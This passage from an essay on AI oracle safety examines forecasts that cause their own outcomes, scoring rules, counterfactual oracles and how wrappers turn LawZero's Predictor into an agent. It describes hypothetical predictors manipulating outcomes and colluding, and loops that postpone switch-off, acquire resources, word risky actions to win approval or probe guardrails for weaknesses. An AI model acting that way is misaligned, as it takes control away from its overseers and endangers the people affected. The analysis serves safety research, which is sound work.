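- 0.10 × 0.90² + 0.90 × 0.10² = 0.09 for the 10% forecast, and
- 0.97 × 0.03² + 0.03 × 0.97² = 0.0291 for the 97% forecast.

A forecaster chosen for accuracy therefore does about three times better by causing the run, even if nobody intends this. Suppose two programs each cover 100 banks like this one. About 10 banks fail if the program always publishes a 10% chance of failure, and about 97 fail if it always publishes 97%. An editor who keeps the program with the better record will keep the one that caused 87 more failures. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* warns that a streak of true predictions can seem to count in the predictor's favor even when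 the predictions caused the outcomes.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two standards for a model that influences the data it predicts. A performatively stable model is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss of any model when each is scored on the data that its own use produces. Both bank forecasts are stable, but only the 97% forecast is optimal.

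Ordinary retraining can lead to either forecast. If the program first publishes 30%, its developers observe that 10% of banks fail and retrain it to publish 10%. If it first publishes 60%, they observe that 97% fail and retrain it to publish 97%. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) regard such retraining as potentially safer than maximising the score, because the starting point, rather than a goal, determines which forecast the program settles on. It is safer in that nothing in the process searches for a bank run, but a bad starting point still produces one.

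### Why scoring rules stop guaranteeing honesty

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who can't affect the event gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier loss is proper, and so is the logarithmic penalty used to train language models. The guarantee depends on the forecaster having no influence. With influence, the expected Brier loss has two parts:

expected loss = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

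The first part is the error in the forecast, and the second is the unpredictability of the event itself, which is greatest when the event has a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster without influence over the event can only reduce the first part, but one with influence can also accept some forecast error to make the event more predictable.

This can make a dishonest forecast score better than an honest one, even when only one honest forecast exists. Suppose the chance that a bank fails is 15% plus half the published figure. The only honest forecast is the fixed point, 30%, which has an expected loss of 0.21. Publishing 0% lowers the true chance to 15% and the expected loss to 0.15, so the best-scoring forecast is 15 percentage points too low. In this case, the dishonest forecast happens to protect the bank. If the chance of failure were 35% plus half the published figure, the honest forecast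 would be 70%, but the best-scoring one would be 100%, which would raise the true chance to 85%.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like these. They also simulated worlds with five possible outcomes, where the forecast influenced the probabilities in a random way. Over 948 runs, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, which is a large error for a forecast that people are meant to rely on.

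Special scoring rules help when there are only two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of them that removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome in its model. Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But those rules penalise the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and they still favour either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast's error arbitrarily close to zero.

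Another approach is to drop the second part of the loss. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) propose scoring a forecaster on an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it produces. Both bank forecasts would then have a loss of zero, so the forecaster would gain nothing by causing the run. But a single failure or survival doesn't show how likely that outcome was. Estimating the gap requires several outcomes under the same conditions, which a hospital may have for its patients but nobody has for a particular war.

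### Asking about each possible response

A forecast influences events through people's responses to it, so users can ask for a separate forecast for each response. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If a forecast of many cases always leads the government to impose social distancing, and distancing always prevents the cases, then no single forecast can be right. But a pair of forecasts, one of many cases without distancing and one of few cases with it, is right whatever the government does.

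Nobody can check the forecast for the option not taken. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates this problem with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The best-scoring single forecast is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the extra care, so these patients keep their 90% risk.

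Asking for two forecasts doesn't remove the problem. The predictor can truthfully report a 90% risk without care and falsely report 95% with it. The hospital sees no benefit and withholds care, so the false forecast is never tested. The predictor's expected Brier loss is 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it had reported both risks truthfully and the hospital had given care. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is unavoidable for a single predictor, as long as the decision maker always takes the option that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike.

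Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and score each relative to the others. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's. Making the patient's outcome more predictable would improve both scores equally, so neither predictor gains from steering the hospital towards that outcome. For each option, the hospital considers only the more favourable of the two forecasts. If one predictor reports a 95% risk with care and the other reports the true 20%, the hospital gives the care and the accurate predictor scores higher by an expected 0.56 points. If one predictor reports only a 10% risk without care, the hospital wrongly withholds care, but a predictor that reported the true 90% scores higher by an expected 0.64 points.

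Hudson proved that under zero-sum scoring, the decision maker takes the option they would have chosen with full knowledge whenever neither predictor can gain by changing its own forecasts. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. The method also works for long lists of options, because the decision maker can repeatedly split the list in half and compare the halves, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

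Hudson then tested the idea in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight background variables. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences tended to choose the actions that looked best. Hudson designed the training to reward predictors for influencing that choice. Without competition, accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit levelled off early. With zero-sum scoring, both kept improving, and the differences were statistically significant.

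A second experiment started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different predictions from one model removed the manipulation faster and more completely than ending the reward for influence did. This is encouraging because an operator may not notice manipulation until after a model has learned it.

The proof assumes that the predictors have the true probabilities and that their only goal is a high score. If two predictors shared the goal of a patient's death, they could give the same deliberately false prediction, and each would score zero. Copies of one model would be especially likely to share a hidden goal, if they had one. Nobody has yet tried the method outside artificial worlds.

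### Hiding the answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is a superintelligent agent that wants to escape, and that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it. The paper describes two designs meant to be safe even under these conditions.

A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer, waits for the event and automatically scores the answer. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a diagram in which no path leads from the real world to the reward.

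Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, profits ranged from 0 to 25. If investors saw it, a company's profit was 60% of the forecast plus 70% of what it would otherwise have earned. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication.

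This kind of error is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A counterfactual oracle would forecast a 90% risk for the intensive care patient, the hospital would give the extra care, and the risk would fall to 20%. The oracle's answers may be of little use for other questions. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) objects that someone who reads the answer is by definition not in the world it describes.

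Scoring hidden answers is also slow. If the system hides one answer in 100, 10,000 questions produce only 100 training examples, and each one leaves someone without an answer they wanted. A more serious problem is that this person may ask again, using a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the first oracle could predict the second one's published answer, so its forecast would no longer describe a world where no forecast is published.

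Rubi and Johannes point out that this also happens when two companies each run a counterfactual oracle. In the bank example, each oracle would predict what happens if its own answer stays hidden while its rival's appears in the newspaper. If the rival's published answer is 97%, the run happens anyway, so 97% is the correct answer for the first oracle too. The same holds for the rival, so both oracles can answer 97% and be right even when the system hides one of the answers. To rule this out, the oracles would have to predict what would happen in a world where no oracles exist or can be built, and Rubi and Johannes know of no way to train them to do that.

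### Restricting the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies. One-word answers make it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to release it. The oracle must also maximize only its reward for the current question, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message across many answers.

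Combining several such oracles can recreate the danger. Suppose people trust any message of up to five binary digits, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask two oracles for five digits each. If they can't check the first half before they read the second, each oracle can supply half of a harmful message.

Limiting an oracle to short answers does little to prevent bank runs, however, because answering "yes" to "Will the bank fail?" is enough to start one. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this and advise against asking questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. That advice excludes many of the questions people would most want to ask an oracle, including most questions about markets, elections and wars.

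### Predictors that ignore their influence

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it chooses what to predict without considering how the prediction will affect the world. They consider this ideal for safety, but think it is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training process that makes it more likely.

A predictor that ignores its influence and one that exploits it would perform equally well in training on historical data, because the model's forecasts never affected anything in that data. The difference would appear only after release. In the LessWrong discussion *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, one participant doubted that any training limited to such data could produce the right incentives. LawZero's rule of consequence invariance removes the reward for exploiting influence, but developers can't tell from the rule alone which of the two predictors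 training has produced.

Even a consequence-blind oracle might cause a bank run. To forecast the bank's future, it may need to forecast what the newspaper's oracle will publish, without recognising that oracle as itself. It would then model a copy of itself that models another copy, and the resulting forecast could be either 10% or 97%. The oracle wouldn't cause a run on purpose, but nobody would know in advance which forecast it would give. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the copy with a much simpler oracle whose answers are fixed in advance. The forecast would then have a single value, but it would describe a slightly different world from the real one.

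### Letting audited code choose

In LawZero's design, Bengio and colleagues would explicitly account for a forecast's influence by training the Predictor to estimate the chance of an event if the system publishes a given number. The Predictor must treat the publication as an intervention, an action from outside that can change the future but gives no information about the past. Otherwise it might infer that systems publish a 97% chance of failure only for banks already in trouble, and so treat the forecast as evidence about the bank instead of estimating the forecast's effect.

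The Scaffold can then try each possible number and keep those that would still be correct after publication. In the bank example, it would find 10% and 97%. It chooses between them using criteria that people have written down and can inspect, such as preferring the lower predicted harm. If bank failure is a designated harm and publishing nothing would leave the risk at 10%, the guardrail should also block the 97% forecast, because publishing it would multiply the odds of failure by about 290.

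This makes the choice visible, but the output is still chosen for its consequences. Someone has to decide that the bank run is the worse outcome, and that decision may be wrong if the bank is hiding a fraud that grows every month.

The intensive care patient shows another weakness. No single forecast would be correct once published, and Bengio and colleagues allow the Scaffold in such cases to release roughly the number that comes closest. A forecast of 70% misses the resulting risk by 20 percentage points, while any forecast that triggers the care misses by more than 50. The Scaffold would therefore publish 70%, and the patient would go without care. The guardrail might not block this forecast, because publishing nothing would also leave the patient without care. Users could avoid the problem by asking for separate forecasts with and without the care, and a Predictor with no stake in the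 outcome would have no reason to distort either one.

Heitzig wants to remove even the Scaffold's choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities built by a fixed rule. The set starts with the chance of the event if the oracle gives no answer. The rule then adds any chances that would result if people read and acted on the set so far or any part of it, and repeats this until nothing new appears. For the bank, the chance is 10% if the oracle gives no answer and still 10% if it publishes 10%, so the oracle reports only 10%.

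But if depositors took the oracle's silence as a bad sign and started a run, the rule would begin at 97% and stay there. The rule prevents the oracle from steering events but doesn't ensure a good result. Heitzig also offers a version that must include every fixed point, which treats them all alike. But a newspaper report that the chance of failure is "10% or 97%" might frighten depositors.

Both LawZero and Heitzig need good estimates of how people would react to answers that nobody has published. Heitzig lists this as an open question, because outcomes can be observed only for the answer actually given. The problem would be worst for a new and unusually trusted oracle, since there would be few comparable past announcements.

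### Could a forecast cause a catastrophe?

The danger depends on why the predictor gives the harmful answer. A predictor that wants an outcome is the most dangerous, because it can choose among fixed points, lie about probabilities and spread a plan over thousands of answers. If many people trusted it, it could take over using only its answers. Scoring rules offer little protection, since it would give up accuracy to get what it wants. The counterfactual oracle's reward removes the motive to escape only if the oracle cares about nothing but that reward. A short list of allowed answers limits the predictor whatever its motive, but it could still start a bank run. A predictor that wanted the run could also deceive the Scaffold by reporting that even a 10% forecast would cause panic, which would leave 97% as the only consistent answer. The main defence is therefore to avoid creating such a predictor,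 which is the purpose of consequence invariance.

A predictor may start without any goal, but if people select it for its accuracy after release, selection favours whatever makes events easier to predict. Hudson notes that, in the worst case, "a dead human is more predictable than a live one". That outcome is much more extreme than a preference for bank runs. People can select only on results they have already seen, and nobody would be left to reward a predictor for killing everyone. Selection could still lead to catastrophe if many small rewards taught the predictor a general goal of making the world predictable. Avoidable bank failures and recessions are a more likely result.

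The remedies work best against this kind of selection. A developer can score only hidden answers, use zero-sum competition, or follow consequence invariance. But none of these stops customers from switching to whichever company has the best record, and Hudson lists economic competition as one way manipulation could arise.

A predictor with no stake in the outcome has no incentive for scoring rules to correct, but its answers still influence what people do. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes accurate-looking forecasts of unemployment that help to cause it, and forecasts of low pneumonia risk that mislead doctors about which patients need treatment. Such harms are usually limited, because the predictor isn't coordinating its answers to achieve a goal.

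One answer could be enough, though, if the world is already close to disaster. Suppose that two nuclear powers ask an oracle how likely war is this week. If the answer is below 20%, neither mobilises and the true chance is 1%. Otherwise, both mobilise and the chance is 30%. The oracle could honestly answer either 1% or 30%, since each would be correct once given, but answering 30% could help to start a nuclear war. Selection for accuracy would favour the 1% answer here, with an expected loss of 0.0099 compared with 0.21, because the outcome is easier to predict when neither power mobilises.

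If the predictor has no stake in the outcome, the useful remedies change the question or control which answer is released. The governments could ask how likely war is if they mobilise, and how likely it is if they don't. The scaffold could select the 1% answer, and the guardrail could block the 30% one. All of these remedies depend on the predictor's estimates of how frightened governments behave, and there are very few historical examples to base those estimates on.

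## How a question-answering system is turned into an agent

In the bank run, depositors read the forecast and decided what to do. A wrapper removes that human decision by acting on the model's answers automatically. A system that only answers questions can then pursue a goal for days without any change to the model.

### The loop

Suppose a hospital's appointment system has crashed and a technician wants it working by morning. The technician connects LawZero's Predictor to a program that can run commands on the hospital's computers. The program then repeats four steps:

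1. Collect a list of possible actions from the technician, a language model or the Scientist AI's own Explainer.
2. For each action, ask the Predictor how likely the appointment system is to work by morning if the program takes that action, given everything that has happened so far.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Record what happened, then start again with a new list.

In symbols, the loop chooses the action a that maximises

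P(goal | a, history).

As with a published forecast, the Predictor has to treat the action as an intervention. Otherwise it would overestimate how well a restart works, because technicians tend to restart servers when the fault looks minor.

Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, which they consider some protection against long-running schemes. The wrapper's record restores that memory. The wrapper also supplies a goal, written as a sentence, and affordances, through its commands. Together with the Predictor's intelligence, these give the combined system all three pillars of agency.

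Here are the Predictor's answers for three actions, with invented numbers:

| Action | Chance the system works by morning | Chance that patient records leak |
|---|---|---|
| A: restart the server | 0.62 | 0.001 |
| B: restore last night's backup | 0.71 | 0.004 |
| C: move the database to a rented server on the open internet | 0.93 | 0.30 |

The plain loop never queries the Predictor about leaks, so it chooses C. A loop that also queries it about leaks, and rejects any action whose chance of causing one is above 0.01, chooses B. The Predictor's answers are equally honest in both cases. The safety of the records depends on whether the person who wrote the wrapper thought of leaks and programmed it to ask about them and act on the answer.

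This brings back part of the takeover argument, because the goal "the appointment system works by morning" has a large loophole. The Predictor has no wrong goals of its own, but it will help with a badly written goal just as well as with a carefully written one.

Small risks also add up over many actions, as they do when a guardrail checks one answer at a time. If a wrapper takes 200 actions like B, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 55%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole deployment a risk budget and dividing it among the individual steps. If the hospital accepts a total risk of 1% over 200 actions, each action is allowed a 0.005% risk. That limit rules out all three actions in the table, leaving the technician with a program that is very safe but does nothing.

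### Why the search brings back power-seeking

The Predictor does not aim to keep the loop running, but the chance of success often depends on how long the loop runs. Suppose each night's attempt to repair the fault has an independent 20% chance of working. The hospital plans to switch the program off after three nights, which gives a 49% chance of success overall. If one of the possible actions is to postpone the switch-off until after the tenth night, an honest Predictor rates that action at 89%, compared with 49% for carrying on as planned, so the loop postpones the switch-off.

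The program ranked plans by their chance of success, and a plan in which it runs for longer ranks higher, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The same ranking favours plans that acquire money, computers or passwords whenever these would help. The limit on leaks doesn't prevent this, because postponing a switch-off leaks nothing. The wrapper would need a separate question about loss of control. Bengio and colleagues offer a suitable definition of that harm, which covers anything that meaningfully reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system.

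Stuart Armstrong, who co-designed the counterfactual oracle, made a more general argument in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, the best plans will use those resources efficiently. The AI is one of those resources, and it may be more capable than anything else the person owns. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

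A plan that would turn the AI into an agent need not say so openly. Armstrong suggests that the plan could be complicated, with the conversion as a side effect, or could involve copying the AI's software into an agent somebody else designed. It could also lead people to consult the AI constantly and always follow its advice, which would make the AI an agent in practice.

One commenter objected that a tool AI told to make a million paperclips and then stop would not turn itself into a permanent paperclip-maker, because that would disobey the instruction. Armstrong replied that the instruction to stop applies to the AI's calculation, and the AI can stop calculating after it has suggested a plan that makes it an agent. The commenter answered that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give the route to Timbuktu. But Google Maps searches only over roads, and Armstrong's argument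 applies only to an AI whose search is wide enough to include plans that change the AI itself.

Another commenter thought developers would more likely build powerful tools by gradually improving earlier ones that had never turned themselves into agents. Armstrong said he could easily construct a toy case where the tool's best plan is to become an agent, and that the main question was how far it generalises.

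The title is misleading about a system like the Predictor, which wants nothing and doesn't search for plans, but only rates the statements it receives. Armstrong's argument applies to whatever does the searching, which may be a wrapper, the Explainer or a person who keeps asking for a better plan. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the objection that, if asked how to cure cancer, the Scientist AI might list steps that include building an agent to find the cure.

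An honest Predictor should give that plan a high rating if it would probably work. Unlike an AI with a stake in the matter, it can also answer truthfully when someone asks how likely the new agent is to escape control. LawZero's guardrail would make this check automatically. A user who removed the guardrail would have to think of asking the question and take the answer seriously.

### Short deadlines and human approval

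A short deadline removes some of the reasons to seek power. If the technician asks only whether the appointment system will work by tomorrow morning, postponing a switch-off that is three days away leaves the chance at 20%.

A short deadline doesn't remove all the risks, because software can gather resources quickly. If the program can rent nine more machines and try ten independent repairs at once, its chance of success by morning rises to 89%, the same as for ten nights on one machine. The deadline therefore has to be combined with a limit on resources.

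Short deadlines are also hard to use for long projects. Curing cancer would take much longer than a day, so a wrapper would have to query the Predictor each day for the action that makes the most progress, and somebody would have to define progress. An obvious definition is the Predictor's estimate of the chance of a cure within ten years, but anything that keeps the program running and funded for those ten years would raise that estimate today, which brings back the long-term incentive.

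Human approval of each step is a stronger protection, if the wrapper requests the right probability. Suppose it requests the probability of reaching the goal if it *proposes* an action, which includes the chance that the technician approves. The technician might approve action C 10% of the time if it is described as "put patient records where strangers may read them", but 90% of the time if it is described as "migrate to a high-availability host". If a refusal ends the attempt, C has a 9% chance of success with the first description and 84% with the second. Action B, with a 95% approval rate, has a 67% chance. The loop therefore chooses C with the second description, which is misleading even though the loop has no intention to mislead.

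The wrapper should instead ask how likely the goal is to be achieved if the action is *carried out*, and a separate program should write the description. Softer wording then gives an action no advantage. The loop still proposes C, but the technician can see what it involves and refuse.

Approval also takes time and expertise. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested AI agents on programming tasks with a limit of 50 minutes each. An agent that issued 100 commands in that time would leave a supervisor at most 30 seconds, on average, to judge each one. Most people would soon start approving commands in batches or allowing whole types of command in advance. A commenter on Armstrong's post asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Approval works best for a few large decisions that the supervisor understands, such as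 whether to move a database.

### How little code a wrapper needs

In 2023, programmers built the first popular wrappers, including Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, around OpenAI's GPT-4. The wrappers had the model divide a goal into tasks and work through them, but they often repeated steps or strayed from the goal.

Later wrappers work far better, and some are simpler. The core of mini-SWE-agent, a program for testing AI models on software tasks, is about 100 lines of code. According to *ProgramBench* (2026), the model issues one command per turn in bash, a standard text interface for controlling a computer. The wrapper runs each command directly and offers no specially made tools.

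*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that mini-SWE-agent scores more than 74% on SWE-bench Verified. According to *UTBoost* (2025), that test has 500 programming problems from real projects, and professional developers checked the problems for clear descriptions and fair grading. *Harness Engineering* concludes that most of the code in larger commercial wrappers adds nothing to scores like this.

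The larger wrappers also show progress to the user, control costs, recover when the model gets stuck and prevent it from destroying the user's files. This matters for safety because minimal wrappers leave out the protective code, and leaving it out barely lowers the score.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared mini-SWE-agent with two other wrappers, Pi and OpenCode, by running the same three models in each on 642 tasks:

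| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For the two stronger models, the choice of wrapper made almost no difference. It mattered more for Inkling, especially on the 51 hardest tasks, where Inkling solved 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode.

A poor match between model and wrapper can greatly reduce the number of tasks the model solves. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On its low-effort setting, the model solved 27 with a wrapper made for software work and 3 with a general-purpose one. But anyone who wants an agent can try several wrappers and keep the best, so such failures are only a small obstacle to building one.

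### What training adds

All these scores come from models that developers had already trained to do much more than predict text. They show that a wrapper adds little to a model that is good at acting, but not that 100 lines of code would turn any knowledgeable model into a good agent. The wrappers of 2023 used much the same kind of loop as mini-SWE-agent, so most of the improvement since then probably came from the models.

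Comparing two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helps to separate reasoning from acting. DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model but gave R1 long training in step-by-step reasoning. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that, in the software wrapper, the March 2025 version of V3 solved 24% of the 50 tasks and R1 solved none. R1's whole run cost only $4.16, about 8 cents per task, so it seems to have given up early or failed to use the wrapper properly. One small test can't establish why R1 failed, but skill at reasoning was clearly not enough.

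The reasoning training was cheap, adding about 5% to the computing bill. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that turning the base model into R1 used about $294,000 of computing time, compared with about $5.6 million for the base model. Neither figure includes staff or earlier experiments. Training a model to act could cost more, because it has to practise long tasks in realistic settings as well as solve written problems.

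Nobody knows how much training a Predictor would need, since no full-scale one exists. Interviewing Bengio for 80,000 Hours, Robert Wiblin said that models with enormous scientific knowledge had until recently struggled to navigate a web page, and asked whether a Scientist AI would have the same trouble. Bengio answered that its training data could include records of what agents did and what followed. The records could come from any agent, so the Predictor would never need to act for itself or receive a reward.

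If that works, it also makes conversion easier. A guardrail for coding agents must predict what a command will do before the agent runs it, and a loop needs the same predictions to choose a good command. LawZero's first planned product would therefore be well suited to use as an agent, even if its designers had carefully kept goals out of it.

The loop would be slow compared with a coding agent, which usually needs one answer from its model per step. A wrapper that queries a Predictor about the success and harm of 20 possible actions per step needs 40 answers, so 100 steps take 4,000 answers rather than the coding agent's 100. Someone could speed this up by recording the loop's choices and training a smaller model to imitate them. The smaller model would propose actions directly, with no harm estimate unless its developer added one.

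### Access rules and copied weights

To stop people from turning the system into an agent, LawZero could try to control who uses it and what they ask. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that a public version would need only two restrictions. Users could ask only factual questions, and they could not ask how an agent would behave (for example, what an expert chemist would do to make a drug). Another copy of the Scientist AI would filter out forbidden and dangerous questions.

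These restrictions would not stop the loop in the hospital. "The appointment system will work by morning if its database is moved to this server" is a factual statement about a computer, not about what anyone would do. The filter could reject the question if it predicted that the answer would cause harm, but most steps in a long plan are harmless on their own. Recognising the plan would require keeping a history of each user's questions, and a user could spread them over several accounts.

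Fornasiere and colleagues also write that the Scientist AI has no drive to investigate the world and "no channel through which a user could instill one". A wrapper is such a channel, because it can query the AI for how much each possible experiment would reduce the uncertainty between two theories, then run the most informative one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero could build almost exactly this on top of the Predictor.

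Access rules bind only people who use the system through its operator. Anyone with enough computers and a copy of the trained network's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) can run the network without the surrounding code, which contains the guardrail's threshold and its rule for blocking answers. Bengio accepts that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail", or tell the AI to fend for itself.

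Copies of a model can leak even when a company means to restrict them. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Other companies publish weights deliberately. This lets outsiders study and improve a model, but no one can recall the copies afterward.

A person with the weights can also change them. BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) reports that an outside team turned GLM-5.3-Flash into an agent for scientific work by using reinforcement learning on physics research problems. The new model scored 7.1 on the FrontierPhysics test, far below the 33.3 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

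A Predictor could be retrained in the same way. Its own estimates of success could serve as the reward, so whoever retrained it would not have to wait for real-world results. LawZero's theorem would no longer apply, because the new training would reward the model for what its outputs were expected to achieve. Consequence invariance describes how developers trained a model and does not prevent others from retraining it differently.

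Better defences may be possible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2025 paper, identifies 16 unsolved problems in data, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring, according to Yoshua Bengio's profile page at the research organisation FAR.AI. Until researchers solve some of them, keeping a powerful Predictor non-agentic depends on keeping its weights secret. A thief would avoid the cost of training and would need only a wrapper and the computers to run the model.

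### An agent built from the Predictor

Bengio himself intends to turn his question-answering system into an agent. He told 80,000 Hours that he could have presented his work better, because he had concentrated on safe oracles while the world was demanding agents. After the guardrail, LawZero plans to build an agentic Scientist AI with the same kind of safety guarantee. Wiblin remarked that critics had once argued against the whole plan because this conversion was so easy.

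The agent would start by asking how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. In the hospital, if leaks and successful repairs are independent, action C has a 65% chance of achieving both and B has 71%, so the agent chooses B. But if C's chance of a leak were 20% instead of 30%, its combined chance would be 74%, and the agent would choose C. This combined probability counts a leak as no worse than a failed repair, so the agent still needs a separate limit on harm, which the guardrail would supply.

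Bengio again worries most that a clever agent could exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. A single harmful plan would almost never get through, but an agent that has learned to predict the guardrail's answers can consider 50,000 variations in private and submit the most promising. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one variation would pass.

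Bengio proposes to train the agent and the guardrail together as one neural network that answers two kinds of question. Training would restrain the policy, the part that chooses actions, wherever the guardrail's estimates are unreliable, so that it never learns to look for plans there. He considers the problem hopeless if an opponent trains the agent separately, because no guardrail is perfect. His solution therefore doesn't cover agents that other companies build, which are the ones LawZero's first guardrail would have to check.

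He expects the joint system to have an exponentially small chance of achieving any "challenging and harmful" goal, by which he means harm that a network with random weights could cause only by incredible luck. His reasoning is much the same as for the Predictor. Serious harm would require large departures from the Bayesian answers, and training penalises such departures. The argument also involves adding random noise to training.

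This reasoning is harder to apply to an agent than to a Predictor whose training never rewards it for results. A useful agent must be able to get results that a random network could not, such as repairing a hospital's computers. Once it has that ability, only the estimate of harm separates the useful plans from the dangerous ones. The guarantee then depends on a sound definition of harm and enough data to recognise it.

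Bengio doesn't think the definition has to be exact. If a phrase such as "harm to patients" has several plausible meanings, the Predictor should spread its probability over all of them. Suppose it assigns 5% probability to a meaning under which moving the database is certainly harmful. The estimated probability of harm is then at least 5%, and a guardrail with a limit of 1% blocks the move. This makes the agent cautious, but it would also make it refuse many harmless actions.

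Bengio and colleagues note that refusing can also do harm, so an agentic system needs a cautious default action, and somebody has to choose one for each use. A hospital, for example, might have the agent call a technician.

So far, the agentic guarantee is only a claim made in an interview. The July 2026 paper leaves it to future work, and Bengio has not published the joint training method, so outsiders can't check whether the policy would avoid the guardrail's weak points or how the network would identify them.

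The experiments he described would not settle this either. Besides retraining existing models, LawZero wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch, then check whether honesty improves without a loss of ability. The mathematical guarantee would not cover the retrained models. Ability has already been hard to measure. Most of the open models LawZero tried did worse on standard tests after a little retraining of any kind, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those tests. A direct test of the agentic plan would train a policy and guardrail together, train another pair separately, and compare how often each policy gets a harmful plan approved. A small version might fit LawZero's budget, but Bengio expects a competitive agent to need about as much computing power as the leading models, and a company, a government or a large donor would have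 to pay for that.

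## What is lost without agency, and why developers build agents

A non-agentic design reduces the risk only from systems that use it. If LawZero finished its Scientist AI and every other company kept building agents, one of those agents could still take over. Other developers will adopt LawZero's design only if they lose little by giving up agency. If they don't adopt it, the Scientist AI could still help people defend themselves, but only if good advice is enough to stop an agent.

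### Why agents might beat tools

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will earn more than tools and also think better.

Agents earn more because they don't wait for people. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If people account for a fraction h of the time a job takes, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

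1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster, which is always less than 1/h. In Gwern's example, a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, so no improvement in the software can more than double its speed.

The better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person who checks its work. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to analyse a set of medical scans and a doctor takes one hour to check the results. Skipping the check saves 10% of the time. If a later version takes six minutes, skipping the check makes the job 11 times faster.

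Human checking may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

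Gwern argues that agents think better because they can choose what to compute, which data to learn from and which experiments to run. For example, a medical trial that examines its results as they arrive can often stop after treating a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting is pointless, because an agent can always decline to act and so behave like a tool.

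The argument about earnings is more convincing than the argument about intelligence. In the latter, almost any choice counts as an action, including a network's choice to spend more computation on one part of a sentence. A network can do that without preferring any outcome in the world, and so could the Predictor. The proof shows that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, but not how much better it would do. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on how many of these useful choices require a goal about the world.

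### How far prediction could go

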